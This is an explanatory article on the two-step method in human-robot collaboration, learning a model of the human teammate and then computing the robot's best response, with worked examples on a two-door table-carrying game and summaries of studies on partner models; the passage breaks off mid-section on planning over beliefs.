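# Modelling a teammate and then acting optimally: the two-step method in robot collaboration and its limits

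## The two steps and why the problem is split

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics that deals with machines sharing a task with a person, such as an arm that hands parts to a mechanic, a car that merges among human drivers, or a program that plays one half of a two-player game. The outcome depends on both the person and the machine, but the designers control only the machine. Much of the research therefore proceeds in two steps. The designers learn a model of how the person behaves, usually from recordings of people at the task, and then compute the machine's actions that score best with that model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes embedding the human model in the environment and using deep reinforcement learning (the training of a neural network by trial, error and reward) to find the best behaviour with it.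 If the model is close enough to the person, the result should work well with the person too.

Whether the model is close enough to the teammate has to be tested empirically. The mathematical step of embedding the model in the environment explains both why the method is attractive and what it assumes.

### States, actions and rewards

For example, a robot and a human might have to carry a table out of a room with two doors, A and B. They cannot talk, and they must each commit to a door at the same time. If both choose A, the table gets through and the team earns a reward of 6. If both choose B, which is wider and nearer the van, the team earns 10. If they choose different doors, the table goes nowhere and they earn nothing.

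| | Human goes to A | Human goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to A | 6 | 0 |
| Robot goes to B | 0 | 10 |

The *state* describes the situation in enough detail to predict what comes next. It might include where the table is, who holds which end, and whether a door is shut. An *action* is a choice available to an agent in that state. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state once the agents have acted, and the *reward* is a number that scores what happened. An agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with a *discount factor* somewhat below one so that later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

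With a single agent, these ingredients make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard object of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, earlier history doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that each state has one well-defined best achievable value, that some deterministic policy achieves it, and that the time needed to compute that policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

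When a second agent is involved, the robot's optimal policy can no longer be defined on its own, because it depends on the human's policy. The robot can still have a *best response*, which is the policy that earns the most expected reward when the partner's policy stays fixed.

### Interaction as a two-player game

The general formulation treats the human and the robot as players in a game. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes the state as a triple of world, robot and human, and gives each player a reward function that depends on the state and on both players' actions. The two functions may differ, and each has parameters that the other player may not know, such as how much a driver minds braking. Each player adds up its rewards over the task. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot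 Collaboration*, start from nearly the same game. They point out that a robot in control of both bodies could compute both policies. Because the robot does not control the human, it can only estimate how the human decides and predict the human's actions from that estimate.

Solving this game as a whole would mean finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, and then assuming that the human follows their half of the pair. Dragan gives three independent objections.

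One reason to split the problem is that solving it whole is computationally hard. Garrido-Merchán collects the known results. When the agents' rewards differ, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if they move only once and the whole game fits in a table. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. When two agents share a reward but each sees only part of the situation, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists.

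A game may also have many equilibria, and the robot would not know which one the human has in mind. Dragan raises this problem for players whose rewards differ. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that most real problems have several equilibria even when the rewards are identical. The game in the table is an example. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, since neither party gains by switching alone, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each picks A with probability 0.625 and the team earns 3.75 on average, less than it would get by settling on either door.

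Finally, Dragan argues that even with unlimited computing power and a single equilibrium, the game's solution would be a poor model of how people decide in everyday tasks. Nikolaidis and colleagues make the same point in terms of bounded rationality, and add that the robot may not know the human's reward.

The objections matter more in some problems than in others. When the agents share a reward and can both see the full state, the best joint plan is easy to compute, because the pair can be treated as a single agent whose actions are pairs of actions. In the two-door example, there are only four pairs to compare. The robot can work out that both should go to B, but it can't make the human go there or be sure that the human has done the same calculation.

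### From two decision-makers to one

The two-step method gives up on solving for the human and takes the human's policy as given. Write *p(h | s)* for the probability that the human takes action *h* in state *s*, and suppose that this rule is known and does not change. The robot, in state *s*, takes action *a*. The original transition function gives the probability *T(s′ | s, a, h)* of reaching a next state *s′* once both actions are fixed. But that next state can come about through any of the human's actions, so its overall probability is a sum over them, each weighted by how likely the human is to take it:

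*T_new(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h p(h | s) × T(s′ | s, a, h)*

The reward averages in the same way:

*R_new(s, a) = Σ_h p(h | s) × R(s, a, h)*

The human's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either line. The remaining problem has states, one agent's actions, a transition function and a reward, so it is an ordinary Markov decision process. The human is now part of the environment, like friction. Garrido-Merchán states as a proposition that this reduction is exact, with the corollary that an optimal policy of the new problem is precisely a best response to the fixed partner. The reduction also holds if the human sees the robot's move before choosing. In that case, *p(h | s, a)* replaces *p(h | s)* and the sums are otherwise unchanged.

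Suppose the model, fitted to earlier trips, gives the human a probability of 0.7 of picking A. Using the payoffs in the table, going to A earns the robot 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average, and going to B earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. A robot that follows the two-step method therefore goes to A, although the best joint plan earns 10. Choosing between the doors at random would not help, since the average would be between 3 and 4.2 whatever the odds.

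This is correct. The 10 applies when somebody chooses for both parties, and 4.2 is the most the robot can get from this human on this trip. But moving from the first problem to the second turns a fact about the human's habits into a fact about the world, so the robot now treats B as a door that works three times in ten.

The example has only one move, so the transition function plays no part in it. Suppose instead that after a mismatch the pair stay in the room and try again, with the human still choosing A with probability 0.7 each time and a discount factor of 0.9 per attempt. A robot that always goes to A then earns *V* = 4.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × *V*, or about 5.8. A robot that always goes to B earns *V* = 3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × *V*, or about 8.1. The best response is now to wait at B until the human chooses it, even though the human's habits are the same as before. This is why the second step needs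 a full computation over states, and not just a prediction of the partner's next move.

In the one-move version the best response was also the cautious choice, which is common when a partner is hard to predict. Garrido-Merchán describes a game with three actions and a shared reward. The agents earn 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 20, and any other mismatch earns nothing. Against a partner who picks at random, the three actions earn an average of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the best response is the third action, even though it has the lowest reward for matching. If both agents learn by trial and error from such averages, they settle on the third action and earn 4, while a central planner would have earned 10.

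So far we have assumed that the partner's policy is known and fixed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the other players' policies are often changing, so the transition function one agent faces changes even when the physical environment does not. Garrido-Merchán argues that the proposition is exact, but that every training run in which several agents learn at once violates its hypothesis. He expects the method to degrade gracefully when the true partner lies outside the class of models considered, and catastrophically when the partner is also learning. This is a judgement about multi-agent learning in general, not a measurement on people, but it is relevant to human partners because they learn too.

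Memory in the partner is a milder complication. Suppose the human alternates between doors A and B. A model without memory assigns each door a probability of one half, so the robot's best response is to go to B every time, and it averages 5. If the state includes the human's last door, the next one is certain, so the robot can go to the same door as the human and average 8. The same method works for any partner whose behaviour depends on a finite memory, provided that the robot can observe the contents of that memory.

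### When the teammate's type is hidden

The robot often cannot know in advance how a new teammate will act, because people differ in skill, habits and goals. The usual solution is to assume that each person has a *type*, learn a policy for each type, and treat the type as a part of the state that the robot cannot observe directly.

The figure of 0.7 could also describe a workforce instead of a single person. Suppose that three workers in four pick A nine times in ten, and the fourth picks A one time in ten. A stranger then picks A with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so on the first trip the robot still goes to A and expects 4.2. If the human goes to B on that trip, the probability that they are one of the workers who prefer A falls from 0.75 to 0.25 by Bayes' rule. The chance that they pick A on the second trip is then 0.3, and the robot should switch to B, which is now worth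 7 against 1.8 for A. If the human goes to A on the first trip, the chance of A on the second rises to about 0.87, and staying with A is worth 5.2. On average, the robot earns 5.76 on the second trip, compared with 4.2 if it ignored what it saw on the first.

The problem is now a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent sees evidence about the state but not the state itself. Knott and colleagues describe the general case, in which the hidden part of the state is the other agents' entire policies and the robot observes their actions. The problem still has one decision-maker. Replacing the unknown state with a *belief*, the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far, turns the problem back into a Markov decision process, because the belief contains all that the robot needs from its history.

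The drawback is that there are infinitely many beliefs, whereas the number of states was finite. Solving the problem exactly over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, so in practice it is feasible only for small problems. Planning over beliefs also gives the robot a reason to choose actions for what they reveal about its partner. In the table example, it learns the same thing whichever door it chooses, but in general some actions reveal more than others, and an optimal policy weighs that information against immediate reward. Dragan's group, working with the continuous movements of cars, found this trade-off intractable to compute exactly and added an explicit bonus for information to the car's objective.

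### Why the partner's mistakes matter

Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, needs no model of people. It was largely how programs reached a professional standard in Go and beat strong human players at StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why that success does not necessarily carry over to teamwork.

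The argument uses two small decision trees to show that a human's unexpected mistake helps the agent when they are opponents but hurts it when they are teammates. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent expects the human to play well and picks the branch where a good opponent would limit it to 3. The human makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7. In a shared-reward game, the agent again expects the human to play well and picks the branch where a good partner would bring them both 8. The human makes a mistake, and they both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

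The door example shows the same thing. If the game is competitive, so that the human loses whatever the robot earns, the robot can pick A with probability 0.625 and B otherwise. It will then earn 3.75 on average whatever the human does, so it needs no model of its opponent, though it may earn more against a clumsy one by looking for a pattern. When the reward is shared, a robot that assumes a competent partner expects both of them to see the advantage of B. It picks B and earns only 3 on average, because the human in fact prefers A. That is less than the best response would earn, and less even than the random strategy from the competitive game. The random strategy would guarantee 3.75 in the shared game too, but it is a poor plan for teamwork, since the good outcomes come from matching on purpose.

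Another problem with self-play is that agents that train together can settle on conventions that work perfectly between them and mean nothing to anyone else. Carroll and colleagues cite agents trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human would guess. This convention is a good equilibrium, but a human partner has no reason to be playing it. This is the same difficulty that many equilibria posed for the game as a whole.

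The argument shows that in a shared-reward game, the robot's estimate of its partner directly affects the score, so assuming an ideal partner is itself a way of modelling the partner, and possibly a bad one. It does not prove that a learned model is the only remedy, or that a rough one is good enough. Carroll and colleagues went on to test the argument in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked.

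### Ad hoc teamwork and learned user models

Two lines of research arrived at the method from different starting points. The more abstract one is *ad hoc teamwork*, the study of agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met and cannot consult beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken (2005) and its formal definition to Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. The 2010 paper opens with strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal, but nobody knows who has a telephone or who is trained in first aid. Robots from different makers sent to the same earthquake would be in a similar position. Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build a single agent that could join such a team and be useful. They also proposed a test in which each candidate agent replaces a randomly chosen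 member of a competent team, and candidates are compared by their scores over many such draws.

Stone and colleagues already describe the two steps. If the teammate plays a fixed strategy, they write, the agent "should simply learn what that strategy is and play the best response." They add that the analysis becomes intricate if the teammate adapts. In their worked example, a teacher and a learner take turns at a set of slot machines. The teacher knows what each machine pays. The learner does not, cannot use the best machine, and always returns to whichever of the others has paid best so far. The teacher cannot reprogram the learner, which may be an old system or somebody else's. Yet the teacher may do well to play another machine for a turn instead of the best one, so that the learner can learn from the result. So even when the teammate follows a fixed, known rule, the agent acts partly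 to influence what the teammate will do next.

Later work relaxed the assumptions one at a time. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists formal models in which the teammates' behaviour is unknown, varies between episodes, or shifts within an episode. The basic approach has changed little. In *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, Nigam (2026) gives every teammate, which may be human, a fixed policy unknown to the learner, and notes that optimising the learner is then equivalent to solving a single-agent Markov decision process. *ReCollab* (2025) uses a language model for the first step. The model classifies the teammate from a record of its behaviour, and the agent then takes the matching best response from a library of policies trained in advance. The assumption of common interest has also lasted. The definition of ad hoc teamwork allows teammates to have their own rewards, but according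 to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of existing work gives everyone the same one. The second step remains approximate in problems of realistic size. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, measures agents against the best response to each teammate, but in most cases has to estimate that response by training because exact best responses are generally intractable in large problems.

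The other line of work tried to fit robots in factories and homes to particular workers. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a hand-finishing task in which a robot holds a part while a person works on its surface. Learning a separate model for each worker took many tedious rounds of training. But in pilot studies, people kept to a few dominant strategies even when a task allowed a very large number of action sequences. The researchers therefore grouped recorded demonstrations into types and learned a reward and a policy for each, so the robot only had to infer which type a new worker belonged to. Participants reported that the robot anticipated their actions, and when the robot's positions were complicated, they finished sooner than when they specified its actions by hand.

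## Building a model of the teammate

A teammate model takes the current situation, and sometimes the robot's own action, and returns a probability for each thing the human might do next. Some designers assume that the person is pursuing a known goal and derive the behaviour from that goal, which takes almost no data. Others record people doing the task and train a neural network to reproduce their behaviour, which takes little theory but a lot of data. Grouping workers into types, as in the hand-finishing task, falls between these two approaches.

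Models also differ in how much the robot can affect the human's predicted behaviour. In some models, the human follows a plan or habit whatever the robot does. In others, the human responds to the state of the task, which the robot can change by moving an object or standing in the way. In a third kind, the human responds directly to the robot's action. In the second step, the robot can use only the reactions that the model includes when it chooses its action.

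### Assumed rationality

The strongest assumption is that the person wants exactly what the robot wants, knows that the robot wants it too, and makes no mistakes. Write *u_R* and *u_H* for the robot's and the human's sequences of actions and *R* for the total reward. The robot searches over both sequences at once,

*(u_R\*, u_H\*) = argmax R(u_R, u_H)*

and predicts that the human will carry out *u_H\**. In the door example, this model predicts door B with certainty. It needs no recordings, only the reward function, and it fails as soon as the person has another plan in mind. Dragan reports that it can still be useful if the robot keeps recomputing the plan. In an online experiment, 234 people solved travelling-salesman problems together with a robot avatar. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept to its first plan.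 A third version of the robot inferred the person's next target in advance and replanned before they got there, and it did better still.

Replanning lets the robot adjust to the human, but the model doesn't account for the human adjusting to the robot. The robot computes the human's half of the plan together with its own, so its prediction of the human's actions stays the same even if the robot then departs from its half.

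A short-sighted collaborator shares the robot's reward but looks only one step ahead:

*u_H = argmax r(x, u_R, u_H)*

Here *x* is the current state and *r* is the immediate reward. The robot's action appears inside the maximisation, so the predicted human reacts to it. Dragan's group used this model for robots that hand objects to people. A person who takes a mug from a robot tends to choose the most comfortable grip, even if they then have to twist their arm or regrasp the mug to set it down on a shelf. With the short-sighted model, the robot can hold the mug so that the most comfortable grip also works well for setting it down. The designers need a formula for comfort, and the prediction will be wrong for people who do think ahead.

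Drivers on the same road do not share a reward, so the group gave the human a separate reward function and assumed that the human chooses the best response to the robot's plan. A car with this model sometimes merges in front of another driver because it predicts that the driver will slow down, whereas a car that treats people as moving obstacles may never get to merge. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward with this model than with the obstacle model. But the model assumes that the driver can see the car's whole plan and always responds sensibly, while real drivers may be distracted by their phones.

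### Noisy rationality and fitted rewards

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to make better actions more probable without making them certain. A *noisily rational* human chooses action *a* with probability

*P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / Σ exp(θ × R(a′))*

where the sum runs over all the available actions *a′*. The number *θ* is the rationality coefficient. At zero, the human picks at random, and as it grows, the human comes closer to always picking the best action.

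The formula describes a human who reacts to the robot if *R* depends on the robot's action, and one who does not otherwise. In the door game, suppose the human cares only about the team's reward. If they can see which door the robot is heading for, only that door is worth anything to them. If they cannot see the robot and think it is equally likely to choose either door, door A is worth 3 on average and door B is worth 5.

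| θ | Robot seen at A: human picks A | Robot seen at B: human picks B | Robot unseen: human picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.998 | over 0.999 | 0.88 |

The formula's main claim about people is that they make fewer mistakes as more depends on the choice. With *θ* at 0.1 and a human who can see the robot, heading for B earns 7.3 on average and heading for A earns 3.9. The robot should therefore go to B, as it should in every row of the table. The model that treated the human as having a fixed habit, with a 0.7 probability of choosing A, sent the robot to A.

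No value of *θ* reproduces that habit if the human cannot see the robot and thinks either door equally likely. B is then the better choice, so the formula never gives A more than half. Either the human expects to find the robot at A, or they have some reason of their own for preferring it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the second route and looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is probable. In real tasks, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the algorithm fits the weights. In the door example, the calculation takes one line. A human who picks A seven times in ten satisfies

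*θ × (R(A) − R(B)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85*

The recordings determine only the product of *θ* and the strength of the human's preference. The human may have a slight preference for A (0.85) and act on it consistently (*θ* = 1), or have a strong preference (8.5) and act erratically (*θ* = 0.1). Both versions fit the data perfectly. But if the robot now offers to hold door B open, which is worth 3 to the human, the first version predicts that the human will pick A 10% of the time, and the second predicts 63%. Designers who fit a reward therefore have to assume a noise level or collect choices at several different stakes.

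The fit also depends on why people behaved as they did in the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator was just doing the task, but people who know that a robot is learning from them simplify and exaggerate. Dragan gives the example of a map with two equally valuable spots. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so the robot may never infer that the other is valuable. A teacher visits both, which is less efficient but shows the robot that both are valuable. The robot needs a different formula to interpret each kind of demonstration.

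### Models of known biases

In the noisily rational model, a person is never more likely to choose a worse option than a better one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that the closest the formula can come to describing someone who reliably chooses the worse option is *θ* = 0, where all options are equally likely. They instead use *Cumulative Prospect Theory*, an account from behavioural economics of how people choose between gambles.

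The theory distorts both the rewards and the probabilities before the human compares options. A gain *R* counts as *R^α*, with *α* between 0 and 1, so doubling a gain less than doubles its perceived value. A loss counts as −*λ*(−*R*)^*β*, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains when *λ* is above 1. The probability *p* of a gain becomes

*w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)*

When *γ* is between 0 and 1, the formula overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The same formula applies to losses, with *δ* in place of *γ*. When there are several outcomes, the weights also depend on the outcomes' ranking. The distorted average replaces *R(a)* in the noisily rational formula.

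In one of the tasks, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21 points. The noisily rational model therefore favours the unstable tower. With an illustrative *α* of 0.8, 20 points count as 11.0 and 105 points count as 41.4. The unstable tower's 20% chance of standing then makes it worth 8.3, less than the stable tower's 11.0. If *γ* is also 0.8, the 20% chance counts as 24% and the unstable tower's value rises to 10.0, which is still less than 11.0.

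Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people built towers with the robot and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. The robot with the noisily rational model often reached for the cup the person wanted, then had to replan. With the risk-aware model, the teams finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also felt they had worked more efficiently, but their preference for the risk-aware robot fell just short of statistical significance.

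In the driving survey, thirty people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light, where they could stop and pay a late fee or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Kwon and colleagues varied the time to decide, the information about the risk, and the risk itself. Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the light turned red 95% of the time, and the two models then fitted about equally well. When the light turned red only 5% of the time, accelerating was better, and the risk-aware model fitted people's choices much better. Confusion about the task is unlikely to explain why they still stopped, because people took the better option 93% of the time when it was far better.

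The risk-aware model's better fit is limited evidence for it, because the researchers scored each model on the same tower-survey choices they had used to fit it, and the risk-aware model has five more parameters. The laboratory result is more convincing because the robot's behaviour improved, but a simple count of earlier choices would also have predicted the stable tower. The extra parameters would be justified if the model could predict choices under new payoffs and probabilities. The driving survey gives some reason to doubt that it could, since the fitted parameters implied that drivers were averse to risk when red lights were rare and neutral when they were common. Kwon and colleagues themselves warn of overfitting when data are scarce. The robot also has to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces.

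In this model, the human and robot move simultaneously, and the human chooses based on how likely they think each possible robot action is. The robot's actual move cannot affect the human's choice in the same step, but it could affect later choices by changing what the human expects.

### Behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning* drops the assumption that the person is pursuing anything. The designers record states and the actions that people took in them, and train a policy *π* to make those actions as probable as possible:

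*maximise Σ log π(a_t | s_t)*

where the sum runs over every recorded step. In the door example this amounts to counting, and seven trips in ten through A give a probability of 0.7. The method needs no reward function. It picks up habits and biases that nobody has named, provided that they appear in the data. Carroll and colleagues cloned recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked in order to train an agent with the clone as its partner.

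A clone is least reliable in states that the recordings do not cover, because the data do not constrain what it does there. Its own small errors can lead it into such states, and so can an unusual partner. If the chance of straying into one is 1% at each step, the chance that the clone has never strayed after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A single clone also averages over people who behave differently. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, note that a model trained on everyone's data does well with the most common behaviour but may miss strategies that few people use. In the mixed workforce of the door example, a clone without memory predicts A with probability 0.7 for every worker, which is wrong for all of them.

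Whether a clone reacts to the robot depends on its inputs. If they include the robot's position and what it is carrying, the clone can step aside or fetch a plate, as the recorded people did for their partners. But the partners in the Overcooked recordings were also people, so the recordings contain no examples of how someone treats a robot that blocks a corridor until they take another route.

### Types found by clustering

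One remedy for blending is to sort the recordings before fitting a model. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) develops this procedure for a task in which a person places screws and a robot drills them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot, and each gave three demonstrations of how they would like the drilling done.

Each type is a table with the probability of every action given the action just before it. Since human and robot alternate, the human's action in this model depends directly on what the robot has just done. The algorithm starts from random tables and assigns each recorded sequence to the table that makes it most probable. It then updates each table by recounting the transitions in its group, and repeats both steps until no sequence changes group. The researchers tried between two and ten types and used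 a score that penalises extra parameters to choose the number. If there were six possible actions, each table would have 30 free entries, and with 54 sequences another type would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 60 to be worth including.

The algorithm found two types. "Safe" workers wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" workers wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was placed. The researchers left out one person at a time and classified that person using the types learned from the others. These classifications matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. They then fitted a reward function to each type by inverse reinforcement learning and had the robot plan with the person's type as a hidden variable. In simulation, the resulting policy did about as well as one based on an expert's hand-made model. It also continued to perform well as the simulated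 human became more likely to place screws at random, while an earlier method that learned from one person's demonstrations got worse.

The real participants mostly repeated what they had demonstrated, so departures had to be simulated with random placement, which is only one kind of unexpected behaviour. A worker of a third type would still be classified as safe or efficient. A type that makes up one in twenty workers could easily be missing from a sample of 18.

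Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions into pots and serve the soup. They reduced recordings of human pairs to sequences of subtasks, compressed the sequences with a statistical model, and clustered the result. A strategy here describes how the pair works together, including how they divide the work. For each cluster, they trained a clone of a human partner on everyone's data and then tuned it on that cluster alone. They then fitted a reward and trained a robot policy with the clone. With a new partner, the robot weights its policies by how well each has predicted the person's recent actions. The clones react to the robot through the state of the kitchen.

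In an online study, 125 people played five kitchen layouts with this agent and with one trained on a single clone. They served significantly more orders with the strategy-matching agent in two layouts, with no significant difference in the other three. The strategy-matching agent stood idle less in all five, but participants preferred it in only one layout and preferred the single-clone agent in another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fitted rewards may have been too similar across clusters to produce noticeably different behaviour. They also found in simulation that some pairs with matching strategies did worse than pairs with different ones, so classifying the partner correctly does not settle how the robot should respond.

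### Partner models in 2026

Recent work combines these methods in new ways. For example, *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) pairs a language model that plans with a separate Bayesian model of the partner. The language model chooses among skills, such as chopping or washing dishes. The Bayesian model infers which skill the partner is carrying out from how probable the observed moves are under each skill, much as the robot in the door example inferred a worker's type from their choice of door.

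The agent does not know how the partner moves, so it uses its own movement controller as a substitute. It also assumes that the partner's next skill will resemble the skills they have used before. This prediction does not depend on the agent's own actions, so the agent can adapt when the partner switches tasks but has no model of how to make them switch. When the agent's estimate is confident but the partner's moves become improbable under it, the agent stops its current action and replans.

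Goel and colleagues tested the agent in cooking games with 12 simulated partners that favoured different tasks. Using the language model GPT-4o, the agent outscored ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, in eight of nine settings, in one case by 1,533 points to 732. Agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher than it did in seven of the nine. With other rules for deciding when to replan, the agent reached similar scores but called the planner far more often, up to 169 times per game in a setting where its own rule needed two calls. No humans took part, and the researchers wrote the list of skills by hand.

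A second approach produces human-like partners without recordings of people. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained simulated players of a moon-landing game under limits taken from research on human physiology. Each player sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, needs a further 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then has to recover before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The player learns to play as well as it can within these limits, so this is still a rational model, but its errors come from perception and movement instead of from the choice of action.

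Twenty people new to the game played it alone for comparison. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained players and 6.12 for ordinary trained players. The constrained players were closer to people than ordinary trained players were on 15 of 22 features of play. They were further away on some, including idleness, as they left both controls alone 31% of the time, while people and ordinary trained players did so about 45% of the time. Simmons and colleagues then divided the controls between two players, training agents to run the main engine while a constrained player ran the side thrusters. These agents scored about as well with unfamiliar simulated partners as agents trained by two established methods. A study with 100 people is planned.

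The constrained players see the craft's position and motion but not what their teammate is pressing, so they react to the agent only through the craft's movement. The researchers designed them this way because an agent trained with a partner who noticed its every input would come to rely on help that a person cannot give.

The third approach tries to make clones more varied. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, published in February, add a hidden variable *m* between what a person sees and what they do:

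*p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm*

The variable stands for inner speech, a short verbal description of what the person is up to. Nobody can record inner speech, so a vision-language model describes what distinguishes each demonstration. A second network learns to generate encoded descriptions of this kind from recent behaviour. The clone then acts on the current state and the latest description. A designer can also type the first description to request a particular style. The clone reacts to a partner through the state and the recent history, like any other clone with those inputs.

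In one robot-manipulation task, the method raised the success rate from 66% to 72% and made behaviour more varied. A different setting reached 80%, with slightly less variety than the plain clone. In one Overcooked layout, the new clone scored 152 with a proxy human, compared with 116 for a plain clone. Trivedi and colleagues present this as evidence that the clones can stand in for people. But the score measures how well a clone plays with the proxy, so an accurate copy of mediocre players would score badly. In the manipulation task, replacing the inner speech with a random vector still improved on the plain clone, so language accounts for only part of the gain.

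### How to choose

The choice of model depends first on how much data is available. With no data, designers can assume a rational partner and replan often, or take limits from published measurements, as Simmons and colleagues did. With a few dozen demonstrations, they can fit a handful of reward weights or distinguish two clearly different types. Clones need many more recordings, and a separate clone for each type needs even more, so Zhao and colleagues trained on everyone's data before specialising.

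A model that scores well on recorded data can still lead the robot to act badly, because some errors affect its choices more than others. In the one-move door game, the robot should go to A whenever the human picks A with a probability above 0.625. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate of 0.95 is far off but does no harm, because the robot still goes to A. An estimate of 0.6 is much closer, but it sends the robot to B and lowers the team's average payoff by 1.2 per trip. An agent can also choose badly when its estimate is accurate. Goel and colleagues found that their agent and ProAgent identified the partner's skill about equally often, 79% and 78% of the time in the most open kitchen. But when the estimate was correct, ProAgent still chose or continued an unsuitable task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for their agent.

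The robot will also create situations that the recordings lack. Imagine 100 recorded trips in which the human could see their partner's choice, the partner always went to A, and the human always went there too. The human may have a habit of using A or may be following the partner, and a model based on either explanation would predict the recordings perfectly. The habit model sends the robot to A for a reward of 6. The following model sends it to B for a predicted reward of 10, but the reward is zero if the human goes to A out of habit. A clone has no basis for choosing between these explanations. A rational model will predict that the human follows, but that prediction comes from its assumptions. More recordings of the same kind would not help, so the designers would have to send a partner to B a few times and see what the human does.

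## Computing the robot's actions, and the cost of a wrong model

Once the designers have a teammate model, the robot is the only decision-maker left in the problem, so they can solve it with standard algorithms. A learning algorithm does most of its computation before the robot works with anyone and produces a policy that gives an action for every state. A planner runs during the task and searches for a good action in the current state. Both assume that the model's predictions are correct, so errors in the model can cause the robot to act wrongly.

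### Learning with the model in the environment

In the learning approach, a simulator runs the task with a fixed teammate model in the human's place. At every step, the robot's policy and the model each return probabilities for their next actions. The simulator draws one action from each, applies both, and records the reward. After a batch of runs, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each robot action with the average for that state, and makes the better-than-average actions more probable.

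In the one-move door game, the modelled teammate picks A with probability 0.7, and the robot starts by choosing at random. Going to A earns 4.2 on average and going to B earns 3, so the robot averages 3.6. Because A earns 0.6 more than that, the algorithm shifts probability towards A until the robot always goes there.

Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked agents this way with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far a single batch of games can change the policy. A team scores only when it delivers a soup, which untrained agents rarely do, so the agents also earned small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot. These rewards shrank to zero during training.

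Competent partners caused another problem. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a good human model from the start never learned to play well, because they could collect reward while the model did the work. Results were better when agents began with self-play, training with copies of themselves, and the human model gradually replaced those copies.

### Search and replanning

For each action available to the robot, a planner uses the model to predict the human's likely action, applies both actions to get the next state, and repeats the process from there. It then picks the sequence with the highest total reward. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With six robot actions and one predicted human action per step, there are about 60 million ten-step sequences. If the planner also considers six possible human actions at each step, there are about 3.7 quadrillion.

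Carroll and colleagues reduced the work in two ways. Their planner assumed that the human would always take the action the model rated most probable. It also searched on two levels, first over tasks such as fetching an onion or serving a dish, and then over the individual moves needed for each task. Both searches used A\*, an algorithm that extends the most promising partial plans first.

Many robots carry out only the first action of a plan, because the human may do something unexpected. They then observe what the human did and plan again from the new state. This updates the robot's information about the state but does not change its model of the human. Suppose that the pair can try the doors repeatedly and that, under the robot's model, the human is certain to go to B. If the human always goes to A, the robot is back in the same room after each attempt, so it makes the same prediction,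 goes to B again and never earns anything, however often it replans.

### Planning over a belief

A robot that assigns probabilities to several types of human can learn from such failures. After each human action, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that a human of that type would take that action, then rescales the results to sum to one.

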